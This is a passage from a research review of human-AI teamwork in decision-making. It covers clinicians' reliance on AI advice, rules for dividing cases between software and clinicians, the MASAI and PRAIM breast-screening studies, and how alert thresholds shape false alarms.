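The 2024 analysis covers few systems that generate text or images, the type people now use most. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analyzed only generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

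The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Its interval overlaps with that of the earlier −0.23, so it does not show that teams have got worse. But it counts against reading the 2024 data as a sign that teams are improving. In those data, the average rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for papers published in 2023.

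In contrast to the earlier findings, teams with some division of labour did better on both tests, and explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory and unable to establish causes. AI agents searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each of three stages, and a second AI agent checked a further sample, so errors that both agents make could have gone unnoticed. The pooled figures mix several fields, including education, software engineering and medicine, and cannot replace a trial of physicians using a particular language model.

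### An inventory game in which the team won

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found complementarity in a task unlike most in the meta-analyses. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants ordered stock for a shop over many periods, trying to avoid both lost sales and the cost of holding unsold goods. A conventional algorithm estimated demand from past sales and recommended an order. In some games, a language model reviewed that recommendation, made its own and explained its reasoning. The table gives average normalised profit.

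| Who placed the order | What they had to go on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm | past sales | 0.376 |
| Language model | algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model | algorithm's recommendation, plus a player's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Player | algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Player | language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |

Players with the language model's advice earned 10.2% more than the better of two baselines: the language model without a player, and players with the conventional algorithm but no language model. Nobody played unaided, so the experiment measures what a language model adds for a person who already has ordinary planning software.

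An average gain of this sort could arise even if no individual did better than both baselines. If weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, the group's average score would beat both the average player's and the model's. Baek and colleagues could not compare each person's scores with and without the language model, because each person played a given game only once. Instead, they proved that the distributions of scores set a minimum on the share of people who gained from teamwork. If 70% of people would score no more than some amount with the better of their own play and the model's, but only 10% score that low as a team, then at least 60% must have gained.

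Their estimates of this minimum were 60%, 30% and 36% in the three games. The two lower figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each comparison involved roughly 20 people per group, and the largest gap between two samples of that size will usually be above zero even if the underlying groups do not differ. The average individual gain was clearly positive in only one of the three games.

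The records of play suggest how people helped. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit. The language model sometimes made the same mistake, and players responded by ordering more than it advised. In another game, involving a blazer, they ordered less than the model advised in summer and more as autumn approached. Players who could see that a delivery hadn't arrived had a specific reason to think the advice was wrong, which readers of the hotel reviews rarely had.

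### Clinicians who keep their own answers

Medical studies usually report good results for AI assistance. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025 and classed the findings of 121 as positive. But these findings concerned whatever outcome each study had chosen, including time saved and user acceptance. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 could not test for complementarity.

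*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 223 dermatologists each rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The dermatologists then saw a rating from a simulated AI and could move the slider. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and the researchers had made it wrong on five of the 24 pictures.

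According to the published counts, the dermatologists were right in 64% of cases before the advice and 65% after it, while the AI was right in 79%. They disagreed with the AI in 1,953 cases and kept their own answer in 1,732 (89%) of them. Only 28% of those kept answers were right.

Küper and colleagues measured appropriate reliance much as in the earlier table of seven clinical studies, but they counted the wrong answers that people changed instead of the ones people kept. When the AI was right, the dermatologists changed 10% of their wrong answers (139 of 1,384), a rate called *relative AI reliance*. When the AI was wrong, they kept 86% of their right answers (487 of 569), which is called *relative self-reliance*.

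Neither percentage is informative alone, because a clinician who ignores all advice scores 100% for self-reliance and 0% for AI reliance, and one who follows all advice scores the reverse. The percentages of a clinician who switched at random would add up to about 100, so a sum well above 100 indicates an ability to tell good advice from bad. In the data of Campagner and colleagues, the sum was 107 for the radiologists reading knee scans and 171 for the orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays.

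The dermatologists' sum was 96, which means that they gave up right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain this. Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion. A small move into this middle zone could turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas a dermatologist who began on the wrong side had to cross the whole zone before the change counted as an improvement. People moved the slider slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice, but in both cases they moved it only about a tenth of the distance to the AI's rating.

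Dermatologists who reported more trust in the system were more likely to accept its correct advice, but also to abandon their own correct answers when the system was wrong. Dermatologists with more experience relied on it less.

### Why people override better advice

*Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*, a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, is about this problem. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, cites the paper and offers several explanations for the lost accuracy. People underrate the AI, even after seeing figures on its accuracy. They want to contribute something, especially when they are legally and ethically responsible for the decision. And they usually have no cue that the AI is making a mistake.

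Some evidence supports the first explanation. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, asked 36 people to detect financial fraud, first unaided and then with a system that highlighted important sources of information. They told three groups that the system was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, and told a fourth group nothing about its reliability. Only the group that believed it was 100% reliable followed it systematically. With 36 people split between four groups, the study is too small to show much about the difference between 80% and 90%.

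Someone who sometimes rejects a system's advice does not necessarily underrate it. If she knows that one suggestion in ten is wrong, she has good reason to look for the wrong ones, but her own judgement may be a poor guide to which they are. Suppose she is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The system will then be right in three out of four disagreements. Unless she can see something specific that the system has missed, she should accept its answer whenever they disagree, even when she feels fairly sure of her own.

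To work this out, a dermatologist would need to know her own accuracy as well as the AI's. The dermatologists in the experiment knew the AI's accuracy, but not that they were right only 64% of the time. An AI with 80% accuracy doesn't look impressive to a specialist who assumes she is right 85% of the time. So we can't tell from the experiment whether the dermatologists underrated the AI or overrated themselves. A hospital that publishes only the software's accuracy leaves its staff without their own accuracy to compare it with.

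In-Mind gives most weight to the wish to contribute, but cites no experiment for it. A doctor who must sign the report would plausibly be uncomfortable copying a machine's answer. A direct test would vary how much responsibility people have for the outcome while keeping the cases and the AI the same.

The lack of a cue is the best-supported explanation, since it fits both the failure on hotel reviews and the success in the inventory game. The article proposes that an AI label its confidence low, medium or high and describe the kinds of cases it handles badly. However, displayed confidence had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis. This may be because it can help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and people then change how they treat its advice.

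### Physicians who follow a wrong classification

Physicians do not always stick to their own opinions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested how doctors decide with AI advice when they have no earlier opinion to defend and can learn from results. They invented a disease and a treatment, and told 105 physicians that an AI had classified each patient as highly or less sensitive to the treatment. Each physician decided whether to treat each of 60 patients, 30 with each label, and learned immediately after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

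The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. Yet the physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. When they later rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave it 69.5 for those labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest, although the correct answer was 50 for both groups.

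In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the treatment had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated the treatment's effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, although the correct answer was zero.

Feedback on every case was evidently not enough here, which complicates Berger and colleagues' suggestion. One patient's recovery could not show whether a label was right, because many patients recovered anyway. The physicians had to compare recovery rates with and without treatment in both groups, and their own choices made this harder. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to estimate how many would have recovered without the drug.

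Differences between the set-ups could explain why the dermatologists mostly ignored an AI that was better than they were, while these physicians accepted one that was useless. The dermatologists knew the field and gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the physicians knew nothing about the disease and saw the label first. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to an established-looking classification may be sensible in such a case, and that the task was much simpler than clinical work. They also recruited participants online and took their word that they were doctors.

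No group in the experiments saw the same labels from a human expert, and no group went without labels. The experiments show that a wrong classification influenced both treatment and beliefs about it, but they don't show whether the physicians would have been more sceptical of the same label from a colleague.

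## Dividing cases between clinician and machine

The dermatologists and the hotel-review readers had to decide on each case whether to follow the AI, and they often chose badly. A hospital can avoid this by deciding in advance which cases the software will handle and which will go to a clinician, an approach researchers call deferral. Campagner and colleagues point out that only one of the two then judges each case, so there are no disagreements to settle. But someone has to predict, before the clinician has looked at a case, which of the two is more likely to get it right.

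### The deferral rule

For each case x, the hospital first estimates the chance that the model will be wrong, e_A(x), from the model's confidence and its record on similar cases. It then estimates the chance that the clinician will be wrong, e_H(x), from her record on similar cases. The case goes to whichever has the lower figure. If clinicians' time is scarce, the hospital can add a charge c for it and defer only when

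e_H(x) + c < e_A(x)

If the estimates are accurate and there is no charge, the team's error rate is the average, over all cases, of the smaller of the two estimated chances of error. It cannot be higher than the error rate of the clinician or the machine alone, and it is lower than both if each is better on some cases.

In a made-up example, an algorithm and a radiologist read the same 1,000 scans, and the algorithm gives each answer a high or low confidence score.

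| Algorithm's confidence | Scans | Algorithm right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 760 (95%) | 680 (85%) |
| Low | 200 | 120 (60%) | 150 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 830 (83%) |

Under the rule, the algorithm reads the 800 high-confidence scans and the radiologist reads the other 200. Together they get 760 + 150 = 910 right, or 91%. This result shows complementarity, and it requires the radiologist to read only a fifth of the scans.

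Deferral also loses some correct answers. If the two parties' errors are independent within each band, the radiologist would have correctly read about 34 of the 40 high-confidence scans that the algorithm got wrong, but she never sees them. At least one of the two would be right on about 974 scans, which is about 64 more than the rule gets right. Deferral gains nothing from differences between readers that nobody can predict. Two readers who are each right on 80% of every type of scan will score 80% under any deferral rule, even if they never make the same mistake.

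Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally infeasible in general. A cutoff on the model's confidence, as in the example, is easy to compute but may not give the best division of cases.

### Training a model for a particular reader

The simplest approach is to train a model to be as accurate as possible on all scans and add the cutoff afterwards. This may not produce the best team, because nobody uses the model's answers on the scans it defers, so its mistakes there don't affect the team's results. Suppose a second algorithm is right on 97% of the 800 scans in the first band and only 40% of the 200 in the second. Alone, it gets 856 right, compared with the first algorithm's 880, but if the radiologist takes the 200, the team gets 926 right instead of 910. When a model has limited capacity, the team may therefore do better if training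 sacrifices accuracy on cases that the radiologist handles well.

Learning to defer means training the model together with the rule that decides which cases go to the clinician, using a record of one reader's answers to the same cases. Campagner and colleagues count Madras and colleagues (2018) among the founders of this research. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) found that the earlier method could fail badly. In one of their image-recognition experiments, it produced a model that never deferred, because the model's error on its training images fell towards zero while the simulated expert's error stayed the same. The model therefore always did better than the expert on those images.

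Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on pictures from 100 categories. A network working alone was right 79% of the time. They paired a similar network with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on some categories and guessed at random on the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, their method beat a rule based on confidence scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Outside that range, the two did about equally well. Few radiologists' skill varies this sharply from one kind of case to another, so the advantage could well be smaller in a clinic.

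### When the reader or the software changes

A rule fitted to one reader can make results worse with another. If a new radiologist in the made-up example is right on only 55% of the low-confidence scans, the score falls from the original team's 910 to 870, which is worse than the algorithm alone. Hospitals change readers with every shift. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is part of a line of research on this problem. Fitting the rule to a hospital's average reader would still send some cases to people who are worse at them than the software.

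The rule also depends on confidence scores that separate the algorithm's right answers from its wrong ones. If the scores carry no information, the 200 deferred scans are a random sample. The algorithm is then right on 88% of the 800 scans it keeps and the radiologist on 83% of the 200 she receives, which again gives 870 correct readings. In a milder failure, the scores rank cases correctly but are all too high, so the algorithm keeps scans it should have passed on.

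Software updates can change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. For cancers that emerged between screenings, the share hardly changed (45.0% and 44.5%). A clinic that treats a score of 10 differently from a 9 would have been applying a different rule after installing the update, even though the update looks like an improvement.

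### Splitting fact-checks by confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried a confidence cutoff on a task outside medicine. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models was accurate. They ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took its most common answer, and used the share of valid runs that gave that answer as its confidence. They also had 475 people check the sentences without AI help, with about five or six people per sentence, and took the majority's answer.

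Results were best when people handled the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The first row of the table follows from the published totals.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Majority of people right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Splitting the sentences this way gave 89.3% accuracy, higher than the AI or the people achieved alone, a gain of about 30 correct answers. Unlike most studies of AI assistance, this one measured all three accuracies, and it found complementarity even though the AI was more accurate than the people. Jain and colleagues picked the cutoff using the same sentences on which they reported the result, which probably inflates it a little, although a range of cutoffs below 0.74 also beat the AI.

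They then tested whether the AI could still help people with the sentences it had deferred. Separate groups of people saw different parts of its output. Only the version that showed search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw only this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

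Splitting the sentences between the AI and a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence gave 91.3%. Some of the improvement from 89.3% may be due to practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and splitting the sentences between them and the AI gave 90.3%. The evidence no longer helped these practised raters, and showing them the AI's full output made them less accurate.

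The best way to help a reader may depend on which cases she receives and how skilled she is. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds part of this into a rule for assigning cases. The rule learns which expert should take a case and what information that expert should see, and it accounts for the cost of each.

The gain from dividing cases may be smaller elsewhere. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining human and AI judgements across several domains added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so even choosing perfectly between them could have added at most 8.9 points.

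### Simulations on old mammograms

Mammography screening suits deferral because most scans are normal and many countries have two radiologists read each one. Early studies applied deferral rules to past cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation by Leibig and colleagues (2022) in which the software decided the scans it confidently classed as normal or highly suspicious and referred the uncertain ones to radiologists. The combination did better than the software or the radiologists alone. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, learns from past cases when to use a diagnostic model's answer and when to defer to a clinician.

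Such simulations combine answers that people and software gave separately for the same cases. They can test complementarity, but they assume that radiologists would give the same answers if they divided the cases with the software. The recorded answers come from radiologists who read every scan, including long runs of normal ones, without knowing which scans the software rated as suspicious.

Old records also don't include investigations, at the time, of women whose scans both radiologists passed as normal. If the software flags one of these scans, the simulation may count the flag as a false alert even though the woman had cancer. To find out whether such flags are correct, researchers have to let the software affect patients' care.

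### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden used AI scores to decide whether one or two radiologists would read an examination. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to switch on the marks only after looking at the images themselves. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman for further tests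 unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

This arrangement is looser than the deferral rule because the software never decided a case alone. It assigned the second radiologist to cases according to how likely cancer was, rather than how likely the software was to be wrong.

Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group, which is 29% more per woman screened in the AI group. Radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the control group. The number recalled who did not have cancer was almost the same, at 772 and 765. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 versus 109,692).

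Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It did not show that AI support lowers the rate, because the confidence interval around the estimated 12% reduction ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

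Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply that only about 11 fewer turned up later as interval cancers (about 82 against 93). Standard screening might have found the other 65 or so at the next round, in which case AI support brought the diagnosis forward. Some might never have caused symptoms, and chance could account for part of the difference. These extra detections raise the AI group's sensitivity whichever explanation is right. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is mildly reassuring, though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description.

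### The PRAIM study

Eisemann and colleagues ran a much larger study, PRAIM, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose for each one whether to use a viewer with AI. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists used that viewer. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

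The viewer had two functions. Normal triage tagged the examinations that the software rated as highly unsuspicious, 59% of those in the AI group. The safety net covered the most suspicious 1.5%. It showed an alert only after the radiologist had read the images and judged them normal. The alert marked where to look and prompted her to reconsider. The software provided no assessment for the remaining examinations.

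The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 (about 9% of all alerts) led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because any cancers among them would be found only during later follow-up.

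Some radiologists also used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. The researchers had not planned for this, and a simulation based on old readings would not have revealed it. The radiologists switched because the AI viewer could not, for a time, enlarge all four images at once, and because meetings about suspicious cases went more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. This switching made examinations in the control group more likely to show cancer, so the researchers had to change their analysis.

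The next table gives the results of both studies. The PRAIM figures in brackets are statistically adjusted for the radiologists involved and for the software's normal tags.

| | MASAI, AI | MASAI, control | PRAIM, AI | PRAIM, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 | 1,679 | 1,202 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 (6.7) | 6.0 (5.7) |
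| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 11,603 | 7,727 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 20.9 | 19.4 | 44.5 (37.4) | 38.4 (38.3) |
| Share of recalls with cancer | 30% | 26% | 14.5% (17.9%) | 15.6% (14.9%) |
| Radiologists per examination | one or two | two | two | two |

After adjustment, the AI group in PRAIM had 17.6% more cancers detected and slightly fewer recalls. Before adjustment, it had more recalls, and a smaller share of them turned out to be cancer. The adjustment is reasonable, and the detection result held up in many alternative analyses, but the favourable recall figures depend on the adjustment. MASAI did not need this adjustment because it assigned women at random.

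Many of the extra cases detected in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Its adjusted detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. In MASAI, most of the extra cancers were invasive.

PRAIM did not measure how much work the software saved. Two radiologists still read every examination, and the researchers could record reading times only in the AI viewer. Examinations tagged as normal took 39 seconds to read on average and the others 67 seconds, but examinations with nothing suspicious on them would probably take less time even without the tag.

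### Augmentation without an AI-only arm

Both studies compared radiologists with and without AI support. Neither had an AI-only arm, so they tested augmentation and cannot establish complementarity. MASAI is strong evidence for augmentation, since radiologists with AI found more cancers than a standard pair of readers while doing little more than half the readings. But it does not show whether the software alone would have done better or worse.

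Existing data from the two studies could not easily fill this gap. In MASAI, the software gave a score of 10 to about a tenth of women, five times as many as the radiologists recalled, so that score cannot be treated as a recall decision and compared with theirs. In PRAIM, the software left nearly 40% of examinations unclassified. To measure software working alone, researchers would have to choose a cutoff for recall and follow up every woman above it, including those whose scans look normal to radiologists.

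*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a systematic review in which AI alone usually had higher sensitivity than radiologists and slightly lower specificity. AI did better than radiologists in laboratory reading studies, but only about as well when researchers compared it with past readings from screening programmes.

People and software may also find different cancers hard to see. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, of 95 cancers, 15 were missed by at least one human first reader and 8 by the AI. Lobular cancers, one of the less common types, made up 6 of the 15 human misses and 2 of the AI's 8. The tumours the AI missed were smaller on average. These numbers are too small to base a division of work on. The totals are also not a fair comparison, because a cancer counted against the humans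 if any one of several readers missed it.

Other screening programmes divide the reading differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader that could send a case to the consensus meeting. This keeps the human and AI judgements independent, but people then have to resolve any disagreement. Denmark's capital region has used software since November 2021 to decide whether an examination gets one reader or two, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI in Danish screening, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and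 the reading workload fell by a third. These figures agree with MASAI's on detection and workload, but the Danish comparison was not randomised, so other changes in the programme could explain part of the difference.

### Harder cases and less practice

If software takes the easy cases, radiologists are left with the difficult ones. In the fact-checking study, people were right on 82% of the sentences that the AI could keep and 71% of those it deferred, so the deferred sentences were harder for people too. The same would probably apply to mammograms. A full day of ambiguous scans may also tire radiologists more than a day with many normal ones, which could reduce the accuracy that the rule relies on.

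A cut in the number of readings also overstates the time saved. Average reading times in PRAIM imply that if radiologists had not read the 57% of examinations tagged as normal, they would have saved only about 43% of their reading time. The remaining examinations would contain about 14 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6 per 1,000 in the full set. Radiologists who know this might look more carefully, or they might recall more women. Neither study could show which, because the radiologists' work still included the normal scans.

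Loss of skill is slower and harder to study. The fact-checkers improved with practice, which gives some reason for concern, since a radiologist who reads half as many scans gets half as much practice. She would also see fewer normal scans, which help her recognise abnormal ones. But reading harder scans could improve the skills she needs most.

The breast-screening studies provide little evidence either way. In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read, so they still read without AI in about half their sessions. Most radiologists in PRAIM also read examinations both with and without it. Eisemann and colleagues add that their data come from an early period of use and behaviour might change as radiologists get used to the software. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence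 of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. But measuring a benefit while the software is running does not show how well the same clinicians would do if it failed. To learn that, a hospital would have to test their unaided reading before they start using AI and again some years later.

When a hospital's radiologists stop reading certain cases, the hospital also loses the information it needs to check its rule for dividing cases. It can no longer tell how often a radiologist would have caught the software's mistakes on those cases, or whether a software update has changed that rate. Sending a random sample of those cases to radiologists would help, and would keep them in some practice at reading normal scans.

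### Scans that no person reads

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, close to the actual 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining examinations just as they did in the study.

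The loss is small because radiologists found very few cancers among the examinations tagged as normal. The AI group had 154,891 of these examinations, from which radiologists recalled 1,905 women and diagnosed 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls. A screening programme could argue that radiologists would save more lives by spending those hours on suspicious scans.

But those 20 women would have received a clear result without any person looking at their images. In the control group, radiologists found another 25 cancers among examinations that the software had classed as normal. A woman whose cancer was missed this way could reasonably ask who was responsible, since the radiologist never saw the scan, the hospital chose the cutoff, and the manufacturer supplied the model, which in PRAIM changed three times during the study. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI-supported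 reading may replace double reading, after an assessment of the risks, benefits and legal implications.

In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Gommers says that the MASAI results do not support replacing health-care professionals with AI but may justify using it to reduce radiologists' workload. The researchers also note that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. MASAI reduced workload by 44% with at least one radiologist reading every scan, so a programme short of staff can save a lot of work without leaving any scan unread. But when only one radiologist reads a low-scoring scan, there is no second radiologist to catch a missed cancer, and the low score may make the first one less careful.

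## How an alert's threshold shapes false alerts and the sensible response to them

The software in the Swedish screening trial gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. Many alert systems similarly calculate a score for each patient and sound an alert when it passes a threshold that a designer or hospital has chosen. The threshold affects how many alerts are false, how many cases the system misses, and whether a clinician who ignores an alert is making a mistake.

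### Moving the threshold

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes the choice of threshold. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) applies it to alerts. Suppose patients with a condition usually score higher than patients without it, but some patients in each group score like those in the other. A graph of the scores then shows two overlapping bell curves. Wherever the threshold falls in the overlap, some patients with the condition will be below it (misses) and some without the condition will be above it (false alerts). Lowering the threshold turns some misses into true alerts but also turns some correct silences into false alerts. Raising it does the reverse.

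The distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It can be calculated from a system's results:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. Moving the threshold changes sensitivity and specificity but leaves d′ the same. To reduce both misses and false alerts, a hospital needs a detector with a larger d′, perhaps one that uses more informative measurements.

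In a made-up example, 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition. The table compares a sensitive system, a strict system and a better detector.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | Misses | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Strict | 60% | 98% | 12 | 8 | about 20 | 38% |
| Better detector | 90% | 95.7% | 18 | 2 | 42 | 30% |

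The better detector has a d′ of 3, compared with 2.1 for the sensitive system and 2.3 for the strict one. The strict system therefore differs from the sensitive one mainly in its threshold, though it is also slightly better at detection. If the hospital raised the sensitive system's threshold until specificity reached 98%, sensitivity would fall to about 53%.

*A clinically interpretable machine learning model for early detection of diabetic retinopathy* reports results for one model at several thresholds, and they show the same trade-off. Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% predicted risk increased specificity from 86% to 95% and PPV from 44% to 61%, but lowered sensitivity from 64% to 45%.

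Earlier warnings tend to be less accurate. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, explain that predicting collisions further ahead means more uncertainty about where the aircraft will be, which lowers a cockpit system's d′ (its ability to distinguish real threats from false ones). A hospital that wants twelve hours' warning of a patient's collapse instead of one may face the same problem.

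### Why most alerts can be false

PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, p:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

For the sensitive system, PPV is 0.8 × 0.02 divided by (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), or 14%. It is this low because the system wrongly flags a tenth of the patients without the condition, and they outnumber the patients with it 49 to 1. If 20% of patients had the condition, the same system's PPV would be 67%, and if 0.2% had it, PPV would be under 2%.

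When a condition is this rare, better sensitivity raises PPV only slightly. If the sensitive system caught all 20 cases and still raised 98 false alerts, its PPV would rise only from 14% to 17%. It would need a specificity of about 98.4% to reach a PPV of 50% at its present sensitivity.

A system can have high specificity and still raise mostly false alerts if the condition is rare. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes a model for a condition with a base rate of 2.8%. At the reported threshold, the model has a specificity of 97.7%, but it raises about three false alerts for every true one and catches only 27% of cases.

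The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* argues that few collision alarms in cars will precede a real collision, even if the sensors are good. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large computer-security operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

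### When an alert is worth acting on

A low PPV does not by itself mean that clinicians should ignore an alert. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true alert and C the cost of acting on a false one. The average gain from acting is

PPV × B − (1 − PPV) × C

This is positive when

PPV > C / (B + C)

Pauker and Kassirer derived a rule of this kind for treatment decisions. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes their rule, in which B is the difference treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and C (which the paper calls H, for harm) is the difference it makes to one who doesn't.

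With a PPV of 14%, the sensitive system raises about six false alerts for every true one, so acting on its alerts is worthwhile only if B is more than about six times C. For the strict system, B needs to be only about 1.6 times C. If B were five times C, staff would do best to act on the strict system's alerts and ignore the sensitive system's unless they had another reason for concern.

Ignoring most alerts can therefore be rational. A nurse might answer every alert in her first week and far fewer in her third because she has learned that six in seven are false. Fatigue could cause the same drop in her response rate, so the drop is not by itself evidence of fatigue.

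For a life-threatening condition, B could easily be hundreds of times as large as C for a quick look at the patient, and the rule then favours looking. But C includes the value of whatever the nurse would otherwise have been doing, so it may be small on a quiet night and large when another patient needs her. The answer also depends on whose costs and benefits count. Meyer and Kuchar assume that these are the same for the user and the organisation, but a nurse who counts only her own time might rationally ignore an alert that the patient would want her to check.

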